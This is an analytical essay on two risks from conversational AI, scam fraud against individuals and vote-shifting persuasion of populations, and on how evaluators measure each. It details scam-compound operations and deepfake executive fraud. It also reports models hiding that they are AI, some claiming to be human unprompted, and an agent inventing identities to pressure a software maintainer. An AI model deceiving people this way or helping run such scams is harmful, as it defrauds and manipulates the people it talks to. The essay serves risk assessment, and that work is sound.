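# Deceiving individuals and persuading populations with AI: one hazard or two, and how to assess each

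## The two hazards and the terms needed to compare them

Developers and regulators who assess conversational AI systems are concerned about two ways of using them to influence people. A criminal can use a chatbot to deceive a chosen person into handing over money or access, and a campaign can use chatbots to shift the opinions of a whole population. Developers often put both under one heading in their safety policies, usually "persuasion" or "manipulation", and the heading affects which tests a model goes through before release.

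### A scam and an election

In May 2023 Jackie Crenshaw, 58, of East Haven, Connecticut, met a man on a dating site who said he was Brandon Miller, a widowed contractor with two young boys. They chatted on the site for two or three weeks, then moved to calls and texts. He sent food deliveries because he knew she worked long hours, prayed with her and talked about buying a house together. Whenever they planned to meet, he said something had come up at work. Then he brought up investing. A supposed broker helped her set up a cryptocurrency wallet, she moved $40,000 into it from her retirement savings, and her statements showed the balance rising. She lost about $900,000 in all, according to Hindustan Times' *A Connecticut woman says she lost about $900,000*.

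This kind of fraud is a romance-baiting scam, in which the scammer builds emotional trust over weeks, mostly by message, and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The scam in Crenshaw's story doesn't require a chatbot, but criminals now use chatbots to run the same kind of scam. In *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, for using ChatGPT to translate ongoing chats and write replies in the voice of, for example, a flirty young woman. The operators sometimes gave the model a biography of the invented woman, which typically included dabbling in online investment. In Reuters' *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (2025), a man who says a gang held him in the KK Park scam compound recalled that many of the forced labourers around him used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages to Americans.

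The election case comes from experiments run before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The computational social scientist David Rand and his colleagues had voters chat with an AI model they had programmed to argue for one candidate. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that views among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly one in 10 respondents in those two countries switched their stated vote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the work, notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real race could differ.

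Those conditions have begun to appear in real elections, though. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes how, ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, companies were training bots to sound like particular candidates and to text with thousands of voters at once. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns use such texting mainly to hear from voters and sometimes to change their minds.

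An assessor could treat these two cases as one hazard because the same model could do both jobs and because the conversations look alike from the inside. In both, a person types and a fluent, attentive partner types back. The number of people involved does not distinguish them either. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports on a trafficked worker in Myanmar who used AI-based software to target some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. The worker reached this electorate-sized audience through one private conversation after another, which is also how a campaign bot reaches voters.

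The case for treating these as two hazards starts with what each attacker needs. A scammer needs one person to believe something false and to do a specific thing against their own interests. A campaign can succeed by influencing many people slightly, and it may not have to tell them anything untrue.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Researchers disagree on how broadly to define "persuasion". *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for instance, treats it as altering someone's belief, position or opinion, which leaves out what the person then does. That is too narrow for fraud, whose purpose is to obtain payment. Google DeepMind uses a wider scheme that covers both hazards. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) set out the definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built experiments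 on them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The scheme has three terms, each a subset of the one before.

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, including honest argument. The person can resist it, at least in theory, unlike coercion by an imminent threat of violence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Persuasion that is not manipulation is called rational persuasion. It supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, its goals are open, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny.

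Manipulation need not involve a lie. El-Sayed and colleagues take from the philosopher J. S. Blumenthal-Barby a distinction between influence that operates outside a person's awareness and influence that stirs an emotion or desire the person is well aware of, even against their considered judgement. The second kind can keep working after the person has begun to doubt a false belief. *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) tells the story of Jean Booth, who exchanged messages for eight months with a man she had never met or spoken to on the phone. On the day he was due to land at the airport, part of her knew he would not come, and she waited anyway. The scammer had deceived her about who he was, but by then the lie would not have kept her waiting without her attachment to him. A test that counted only false beliefs would miss the effect of that attachment.

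| Form of persuasion | How it works | In a romance-baiting scam | In an election campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts and sound reasons, offered openly | At most a supporting part | An accurate summary of a candidate's tax policy |
| Manipulation without a false belief | Pressure on emotions or biases | Affection, guilt, hurry | Stoking fear of an out-group |
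| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | An invented lover, a fake trading platform | Bots that pose as local voters, invented quotations |

### Where the terms and the hazards come apart

Fraud always involves deception, though not every message in it is false. A romance-baiting scam depends on an invented identity and a fake platform, and executive impersonation depends on someone posing as a senior manager to order a payment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and found that scammers often let victims make real withdrawals early on. These withdrawals support the false belief that the platform is genuine, so an assessor cannot find the deception by checking statements one at a time.

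Population-scale persuasion does not require deception. It can use deception, as a covert influence operation does when its accounts pose as ordinary citizens, but it can also rely on facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that Rand's team coded 27 rhetorical strategies in its chatbots' messages and found that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Some experiments deliberately exclude deception. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to talk people out of misconceptions about economics as persuasively as it could, without fabricating evidence or deceiving anyone.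 The experiment still tested persuasion, whereas a test of fraud has to include deception.

This split is not clean, for two reasons. First, true facts do not guarantee rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a model can influence people harmfully, and a bot that argues for one candidate is designed to pick facts that favour that candidate. Second, the same accurate messages could count as rational persuasion if the bot announces its purpose, but as manipulation if it pretends to be a neighbour.

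The other complication is that false claims are not always deception. Most of the claims that Rand's team checked were accurate, but the models made some errors, and made more when they argued for right-leaning candidates. The models were instructed to stick to facts and nobody intended the errors, so they are not deception under a definition that requires it to be deliberate. But El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs* as ones that exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, with no condition about intent. An accidental false claim can therefore be a manipulative output without being deception. The choice of definition hardly matters for fraud, because a human operator intends to deceive, but for mass campaigns it determines whether accidental falsehoods count, and these may reach a great many people.

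El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

No single word fits both hazards. "Deception" covers all fraud but not truthful persuasion campaigns. "Manipulation" covers all fraud and an uncertain share of mass persuasion. "Persuasion" covers both hazards, but also the ordinary work of teachers and doctors.

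### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The Google DeepMind researchers distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's capacity to decide for themselves, whether or not the attempt works. On their account, manipulation always carries process harm and is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that its wrongness counts against it even when other considerations outweigh it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or act. It occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests.

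Rational persuasion carries no process harm, but its outcome can still be bad. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

Fraud fits this scheme well. Crenshaw suffered both process harm and outcome harm. OpenAI found chats in which the target recognised the scam and told the scammer to go away, which is process harm with little or no outcome harm.

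The election case fits these definitions badly. Suppose a chatbot says openly that it supports a candidate, offers accurate arguments and changes one vote in 10. No voter has suffered process harm. Outcome harm is also hard to find, because it is defined by the interests of the person persuaded, and a voter who switches after hearing true arguments may have lost nothing. One could say that campaigns exist to change votes this way. The remaining worry is about the public as a whole. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the concern that contests now decided by human motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. That harm would have no individual victim, and the worry is arguably more about who holds power than about how anyone was persuaded.

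Akbulut and colleagues suggest that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society, and accept that one-to-one experiments only partly address manipulation at that level. Money lost to fraud adds up with each victim, but small shifts in voting intention may have no effect until together they change who wins an election.

### Capability, propensity, efficacy and uplift

Assessors also need terms for what they measure. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to make it do so. Propensity is how often it does something, such as using manipulative tactics, under given instructions. Efficacy is how much people exposed to the model change their beliefs or behaviour.

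The 2026 experiments show how propensity and efficacy differ in practice. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition it was also told to use such cues, and in the other it was instead told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. To measure efficacy, they asked participants for their view on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, offered them a chance to act on it with real stakes, such as giving up part of a bonus, and compared them with people who had only read information cards. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" in some places and "manipulative efficacy" in others. They note that it captures any change after a conversation that may have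 mixed manipulative cues with other persuasion, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

Propensity, or how often a model manipulates people unprompted, is of little use in assessing fraud, because the criminal writes the prompt. The model's ability to help a determined user matters far more. For mass persuasion by accurate argument, propensity could be close to zero while efficacy is high, so an assessor who only counted manipulative cues would pass the model. Propensity matters most where a business gives a chatbot an innocent-looking goal, such as promoting a particular fund, and the model pressures people without being told to.

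Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the best alternative. It is easy to confuse with an average effect, which compares people exposed to the model with a control group:

- average effect = mean change in the treated group − mean change in the control group
- uplift = attacker's result with the model − attacker's result with the best alternative

Gressel and colleagues ran a comparison close to the second kind. For a week, 22 participants each texted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. Compliance with requests was 46% for the agent and 18% for the human operators. With so few participants, the size of that gap is uncertain, and it equals a crime syndicate's uplift only if the study's human operators were as good as the staff the syndicate would otherwise use.

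Vargiu and Nai put the average effect in the American voter experiment at around 2 to 3 points on the 100-point scale, which is a figure of the first kind. Calculating uplift would require subtracting what the campaign could have achieved by other means. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, which suggests some uplift, though points on an attitude scale and shares of the vote are different units.

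Uplift can also take the form of higher volume. The worker in Kinetz's investigation said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. If software lets one worker handle ten times as many targets with the same success rate, there are ten times as many victims, but a test that measures success per conversation would show no uplift.

### Thresholds, and what the label decides

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most advanced models states which severe risks it will test for and how it will respond. The response usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require extra safeguards. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that it concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically change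 beliefs and behaviors in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could lead to severe harm.

The label matters because evaluators design their experiments to fit it. If the category is manipulation in direct conversation, they will tend to run studies in which the model itself manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues ran such studies on public policy, investments and dietary supplements. They say they left out companionship and romance, effects on groups, and the use of a model to write manipulative or deceptive content for influence campaigns. But Crenshaw's case depended on romance, and a covert influence operation may depend on content that a model writes for other accounts to post. A developer could therefore run these studies carefully and report a result for "harmful manipulation" without having measured either of these uses.

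## Describing the threat: who attacks, whom, and what counts as success

An assessor can avoid that gap by describing each threat before choosing a test for it. A threat model describes who causes the harm, against whom, by what steps and with what result. To compare two threats, the assessor needs the same entries for both: the attacker, the target, the share of targets who must yield for the attack to succeed, the length of contact, the cost per target, who notices, and the form of the harm. Targeted deception needs two sets of entries because romance-baiting and executive impersonation work very differently.

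### Romance-baiting scams

Gressel and colleagues give the most detailed account of the scam compounds, based on interviews with 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample leans towards people who had got out and were willing to talk.

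The attacker is an organised crime syndicate run much like a company, with divisions, a human resources department and formal training. The people who type the messages are often captives. Fortune (2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of people are in forced labour in the industry, and that workers usually work 12 to 16 hours a day. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker in Kinetz's investigation, said supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. The managers are the attackers who matter to an assessor, because they decide whether to use a model or more forced labour.

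Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers message large numbers of people, often with a text apparently meant for someone else or from a social media profile set up with a bought identity. In the first few conversations, they have to learn the target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. Workers ask the rest to move to an encrypted app, where the original platform can no longer see the messages.

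The Line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker messages the target every day, mirrors their interests and gradually brings up investing, as a kind of mentoring. Workers follow scripts and play a set character. One survivor from Myawaddy, Myanmar, played a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry. The scammers chose this industry because most men would not ask much about it, and because it suggested she didn't need their money.

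In the Sinker stage, senior operators take over from the worker. They get the target onto a fake investment platform and press for larger and larger sums. When the target tries to withdraw money, they invent fees or claim the account is frozen. One trafficked worker had heard from a team leader that a copy of the platform cost little more than $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

The Line can also be much shorter. Koorimannil's instructions gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. His figures also suggest that the first stage filters out most targets. He targeted 50,000 people in a month but chatted with only about 100 on a typical shift. Even if those 100 had been new people every time, they would have come to about 3,000 that month, so he can have given most of the 50,000 little attention himself.

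Gressel and colleagues worked out who did what in one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by human resources staff. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, which consist almost entirely of text conversation. The other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and the technical systems. These percentages come from one division, but insiders across the whole sample described the same handover to senior staff.

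From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it to polish the tone of a draft, to translate, and to write replies to messages they pasted in from victims. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. A minority described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once.

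None of the insiders reported a scam in which a model ran the whole Line without people, mainly, they said, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access. They said syndicates give the Sinker only to their most skilled human operators because it is short and decisive, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep running the Sinker even if models take over the earlier stages. If they are right, the model ability that matters most to a syndicate is keeping up a warm and believable relationship, which a model could do without ever asking anyone for money.

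The point about cost may already be out of date. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* describes a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026. A studio in China ran more than 20 versions of a dating app, and about three in four profiles that users saw were Claude personas instructed never to say they were automated. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person. The studio kept paid humans mainly for live video calls.

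The app sold credits for more conversation and was not a romance-baiting scam. The technology analyst Ma Rui told CNA that this differs from building trust in order to take $20,000 from someone's retirement account. But the studio found it worthwhile to have models handle most of the friendly conversation that makes up the Line, and it presumably had no captive workforce that would have been cheaper. The cost barrier that Gressel and colleagues heard about in 2024 and 2025 may therefore hold only where labour is forced.

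Victims tend to notice the fraud late and may never notice that AI was involved. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud. A romance-baiting scam could fall under either heading. According to PPC Land, the center's analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. By that count, AI played a part in $632 million of the investment losses, or about 7%. Since all 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT daily, the share is probably low more because victims couldn't detect the AI than because scammers rarely used it.

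### Executive impersonation

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, to fraudsters. Arup later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator, describes the case without naming the company. A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office emailed the employee and invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He joined and received instructions to make payments. The fraudster then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

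Police told reporters that everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the fraudsters had taken public video and audio of the people they impersonated from YouTube and made the footage in advance, so it involved no dialogue with the employee. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post.

The employee already had a reason to obey his chief financial officer, and the fraudsters borrowed that authority, so they did not have to spend weeks building trust with a stranger. Fortune reports that the employee had suspicions at first but put them aside. The secrecy of the supposed deal would also have given him a reason not to ask colleagues about it.

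The evidence for urgency is weaker. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the fake executive spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. That kept the employee from asking questions, but it isn't clear how tight a deadline he thought he had.

The weakness in payment checks is easier to see. One employee was able to send a very large sum to five accounts on his own authorisation. He discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and the same check before the first transfer would probably have stopped it.

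A test of persuasive conversation would have missed the fake meeting in this attack, because the meeting involved no conversation. The AI supplied faces and voices, and any competent fraudster could have written the accompanying messages. The government's account includes a second, similar case. In May 2024 a fraudster posing as the UK chief financial officer of a multinational trading company contacted an employee on WhatsApp, played altered video during a meeting of nearly 30 minutes, and obtained almost HK$4 million.

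Fraudsters can impersonate people in live calls as well as in recordings. Gressel and colleagues found that short video calls with a swapped face were routine in the operations their later interviewees described. According to SecureWorld's *FBI*, criminals now also clone an executive's voice and phone an employee to confirm a fraudulent payment order that the employee has already read.

The FBI counts such fraud under business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion in 2025. Businesses attributed just over $30 million of that, about 1%, to scams with a confirmed AI component, though the undercounting described above applies here too. The harm falls mostly on organisations, and a single payment can be very large.

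### Choosing whom to pursue

A fraudster has to decide which targets are worth the effort. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of false positives, people who take up the scammer's time and never pay. He calls a target viable if the attacker would end up with their money, so a rich person whose bank blocks the transfer is not viable.

Let p be the probability that a target is viable, G the attacker's net gain from a viable target, and C the cost of an attack. The attacker should go ahead if

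p × G > (1 − p) × C

Since G is the gain after costs, the sum taken from the victim is G + C, and the rule simplifies to

p × (G + C) > C

An attack is profitable on average when the probability of success times the money taken exceeds the cost. Suppose each victim pays $20,000. If each conversation costs $200, the scammer breaks even when 1% of targets pay. If it costs $2, the scammer needs only 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

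The same rule applies to executive impersonation. For a payment of $25.6 million, a fraudster could spend up to $25,600 on an attempt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, which is enough to justify making a video for one employee.

Scammers try to guess who will pay, but their guesses are imperfect. Pursuing more of the viable people, meaning those who would pay, therefore also means spending effort on more people who never will. Herley shows that the most profitable strategy leaves many viable people alone, and that the share left alone rises quickly as viable people become rarer. In one of his examples, a successful scam gains nine times what a failed attempt costs, and a scammer shown one viable and one non-viable person can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the scammer does best by pursuing about 82% of the viable people. If only 1% is viable, the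 best share to pursue falls to 34%.

Cheaper conversation removes much of this protection. Take 100,000 people of whom 100 would pay $20,000 each, and a scammer who guesses as well as the one in Herley's example. His formula then gives these results:

| Cost per conversation | Viable people the scammer pursues | Other people the scammer pursues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | about 36 of 100 | about 1,500 |
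| $2 | about 98 of 100 | about 64,000 |

The number of victims nearly triples, even though the calculation assumes the scammer is no more convincing. About 62,000 more people who would never pay also have to deal with a scammer. The $2 figure is only an illustration, and a real syndicate would still have to pay the senior staff who run the Sinker. But they spend time only on people who already trust the scammer, so the cost of employing them does little to limit how many conversations the syndicate can start.

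Herley uses the model to explain the crude emails his title refers to. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering a reply takes work. An absurd story about West African millions puts off nearly everyone who would later see through the scam, so most of the people who reply are unusually gullible. On this account, a more believable email would bring in more victims, but also so many people who reply and never pay that profit would fall.

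Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates, and that the familiar story might be an easy format that newcomers copy with little success. This is a good objection to his reading of the emails, but the break-even rule does not depend on that reading. The interviews with compound insiders also show scammers openly screening people, as Herley inferred, by questioning them early and dropping the unpromising ones. If models make replying less work, scammers will have less reason to put off doubters with an absurd story, and an assessor should expect more believable openings aimed at more careful people.

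Lower costs could also bring in smaller attackers. Herley notes that a scammer with little money can go broke before finding a first victim, even with a strategy that would be profitable in the long run. If each attack costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has roughly a 60% chance of running out of money first. At $2 per attack, the same budget covers 5,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim falls below 1%.

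### Shifting the views of a population

The attacker in population-scale persuasion may be a political party, a company, a lobby group or a foreign state. It may act openly and legally, as the campaigns now texting voters do, or through a covert influence operation. "Attacker" is an awkward word for some of them, but the threat model still has to specify who is trying to change people's minds.

The target is a group, such as the voters in one constituency or the parents of a country deciding about a vaccine. Success depends on the average effect and on three other quantities. Reach is the number of people the messages get to. Persistence is how much of the average effect remains when people act. The closeness of the contest determines how much change it takes to alter the result. For an election, reach, average effect and persistence combine like this:

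votes gained = people reached × average effect on the vote × share of the effect that lasts

The average effect here has to be measured in votes rather than points on an attitude scale, because a voter can come to like a candidate more and still vote for the other one.

An average is also a net figure. If a chatbot wins over some voters and annoys others into voting the opposite way, the campaign gains only the difference. A scammer has less of this problem, because someone repelled by the message deletes it, and the scammer loses only the time already spent on them.

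The two hazards also differ in how long the effect must last. A fraudster needs the victim to hold the false belief until the money is transferred, which took about a week at Arup. A campaign that talks to voters in September needs the effect to last until they vote, even as the opposing side talks to them too.

Closeness matters because most elections have a sharp cut-off. A voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and a supporter who votes instead of staying at home changes it by one. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If 269 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. In an election decided by a million votes, 269 switches would not have changed the winner.

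Some population-scale harms don't depend on crossing a threshold. If a campaign persuades parents to refuse a vaccine, each refusal adds some risk for that child and for others, so a small average effect across a large population does damage even when there is no close contest to swing. An assessor should say whether the outcome depends on a threshold before deciding which effects are too small to matter.

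Campaigns and scammers can both choose their targets, but scammers can more easily tell whether they chose well. A scammer who looks for lonely people with savings learns from each payment whether the guess was right. A campaign can concentrate on undecided voters in close districts, but under a secret ballot it never sees how any one person voted. It has to estimate its success from polls or from experiments with a control group, so it may not find out that it spent a great deal on messages that had no effect.

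The same difficulty makes successful persuasion hard to notice. Voters may know that a bot is texting them and still be unable to say whether it changed their vote. If the bot is covert, a platform or the model's developer may detect the accounts but not know how many minds they changed. Romance-baiting, by contrast, leaves a bank record, and the victim eventually learns that they have lost money.

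### The same 100,000 people

Fraud and political persuasion can have the same success rate but very different results. In an invented example, a fraudster and a political campaign each contact 100,000 people and succeed with 1 in 1,000. The fraudster takes $20,000 from each of 100 people, or $2 million in total, while the campaign gets 100 people to switch their vote, which changes the margin by at most 200.

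Whether either result is worth having depends on the cost of contact. At $2 per conversation, the fraudster and the campaign each spend $200,000. The fraudster keeps $1.8 million, while the campaign has paid $2,000 for each vote. At $200 per conversation, each spends $20 million, and the fraudster loses $18 million unless the screening filters out most of the people who would never pay.

Now suppose that for every person who yields, another reacts against the message and does the opposite. The campaign gains 100 votes and loses 100, for no net change, while the fraudster still has $2 million. A fraudster needs only a few people to yield, but a campaign has to shift the average vote or find a contest so close that a few votes decide it.

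A campaign with a larger average effect looks much more dangerous. If it gained one vote for every 100 people it reached, and the effect lasted, the same 100,000 contacts would bring 1,000 votes, though most of the people contacted would still vote as they had intended.

The rule has exceptions, since a propagandist who wants a handful of readers to commit violence also depends on a few people. But the rule affects how an assessor reads a result. The fraudster's $2 million averages $20 per person contacted, but it came from 100 people who each lost $20,000. An experiment with 1,000 participants would include one such victim on average, and more than a third of the time it would include none.

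| Entry in the threat model | Romance-baiting scam | Executive impersonation | Population-scale persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Crime syndicate, often with forced workers | Fraudster who copies a senior manager | Party, company, lobby group or state, acting openly or covertly |
| Target | Individuals with savings who seem lonely or trusting | An employee who can send money or grant access | Voters or another large group |
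| Share who must yield | Very small: 1% at $200 per conversation and 0.01% at $2, for a $20,000 gain | One person, if the payment is large | Enough to move the average, or a few in a very close contest |
| Length of contact | Days to months | Minutes to about a week | One message or many, with an effect that must last until people act |
| Cost per target | Low in the Hook, higher in the Line, falling if models do more of the talking | Can be high, because one payment may cover it | Has to be low, because each changed vote is worth little |
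| Who notices | The victim, often late and without noticing the AI | The company, once someone checks with the real manager | Possibly nobody, since measuring the effect takes a comparison group |
| Form of the harm | Lost savings and emotional injury, plus the abuse of forced workers | A large loss to one organisation | A changed election or many changed decisions, often with no identifiable victim |

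## Measuring whether a model can deceive one person for gain

The most direct test of targeted deception would measure how much money a model could get by defrauding real people. No ethics board would approve that, so researchers replace parts of the crime with something harmless. They use a simulated victim, invented secrets, a week of contact instead of the months a scammer might take, or a free app instead of a fake investment. To interpret a result, an assessor has to know which parts the researchers replaced and how that could have changed the outcome.

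### Simulated targets and missing targets

The easiest way to run such a test without deceiving real people is to have a second model play the victim. OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are older tests of this kind. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a chosen codeword.

Researchers still stage such games. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) had each of eight models play both scammer and target against every other model and itself. The study left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to write scam content at the first turn. That made sense for a study of how scam conversations develop, but the results cover only models that complied.

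A simulated victim can be much more gullible than a real person. Developers train chat models to be agreeable, and a model has no savings to lose, so it may hand over imaginary money because the scene seems to call for it. A simulated victim can also be too suspicious, since a model trained on thousands of warnings about scams may spot a familiar script that a lonely person would not. The same attacker may also score differently when a different model, such as a newer one, plays the victim.

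Simulated games are still useful for cheap, repeated checks if the assessor uses the same simulated victim each time. A large jump in win rate between two versions of a model would be a reason to run a trial with people. But the win rate should not be treated as an estimate of how many people the model could deceive unless someone has tested the same models on both simulated victims and people and found that the results agree.

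Another approach is to grade the help a model would give a criminal, without involving a victim. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They wrote sets of 12 requests about romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft, covering six stages from planning to reaching more victims. Some sets stated a criminal purpose, and others gave a harmless-sounding reason for the same requests. They gave the requests to 14 models, and another model graded each answer from 1 to 6. On the scale for practical usefulness, 1 was a refusal, 2 was generic information and 4 was material a criminal could use immediately.

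About 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2 on that scale, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Mai and colleagues conclude that information from the models gives criminals relatively little uplift unless they make an extensive effort to get around the safeguards.

The scores reflect refusals more than ability, however. When the requests sounded harmless, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to remove its refusals had the highest predicted score for practical usefulness, 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and is unlikely to write a better scam than Claude Sonnet 4.5 if neither refused. A low score is therefore evidence that a model's safeguards work against simple attempts, but not that the model would be bad at deceiving people.

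The grading also has no comparison with what a criminal could find or write without a model. Mai and colleagues relied on experts to judge what a web search would turn up, and they recommend adding human comparisons. Their test covers text only, so it would not capture the faces and voices that deceived the Arup employee. Nor would it capture an agent that deceives someone on its own initiative. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Agents Accused of Social Engineering* reported such a case, which AISI disclosed in August 2026. An agent created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

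Developers do not always treat fraud as a separate category in their safety reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, for example, divides its preparedness assessment into chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. A fraud test could come under cybersecurity, but a reader looking for a result on romance scams would find no heading for it.

### What the target knows

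Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, whereas a scammer hides both facts. AISI warns that people who don't know whether they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely and become easier to deceive. Its RealityTest benchmark checks whether models admit to being AI when asked, using questions based on how people ask in practice.

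In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and all of them hid that they were AI when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to when this helped with the task. A real scammer could therefore get most models to hide that they are AI, so fraud tests should be run without telling the target that they are talking to an AI.

A target's knowledge of the danger also matters. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested this with voice phishing, or "vishing", in which a fraudster obtains information by phone. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them invented secrets to protect. Each participant received three calls from an AI system without knowing that the caller was an AI. Two calls were innocent. In the other, the AI posed as someone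 with a reason to ask for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number.

Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) gave the secret away. The researchers had divided all the participants into four groups of 60 with increasingly explicit warnings. In the group told only to act professionally, 46 people (77%) gave the secret away. In the group told that the company had already suffered phone attacks and that employees were responsible for protecting its information, 20 people (33%) did.

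The same system's success rate was therefore 77% or 33%, depending on what people had heard beforehand. An assessor who reports a single rate should say how much warning the targets had. The warnings in the experiment came minutes before the calls, while an employee may have had fraud training a year ago.

Role-play makes the rates hard to apply to real offices. The participants had nothing of their own to lose and their role was to help callers, which probably made them more willing to disclose. But they knew they were in a study and had told the recruitment site they would take part in studies involving deception, which may have made some of them more suspicious than a busy secretary. Of the 116 who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. A real company would want employees to do the same, and a similar check with head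 office exposed the Arup fraud.

Executive impersonation depends on whether the employee believes the order comes from the chief financial officer. Testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one is simpler, but it doesn't measure that belief. A human impostor can create the belief too, and recognizing his voice as human doesn't protect the employee. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that listeners classified recordings of scam calls correctly only 37.5% of the time. They often mistook AI voices with hesitations and breathing sounds for human ones, and monotonous human voices for AI. This suggests that employees can't reliably recognize an AI voice by listening, but it doesn't show how many would obey the caller.

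### Length of contact

The calls in the vishing experiment could last up to ten minutes. A test that short may simulate executive impersonation fairly well, but not romance-baiting, where the scammer has to build trust first.

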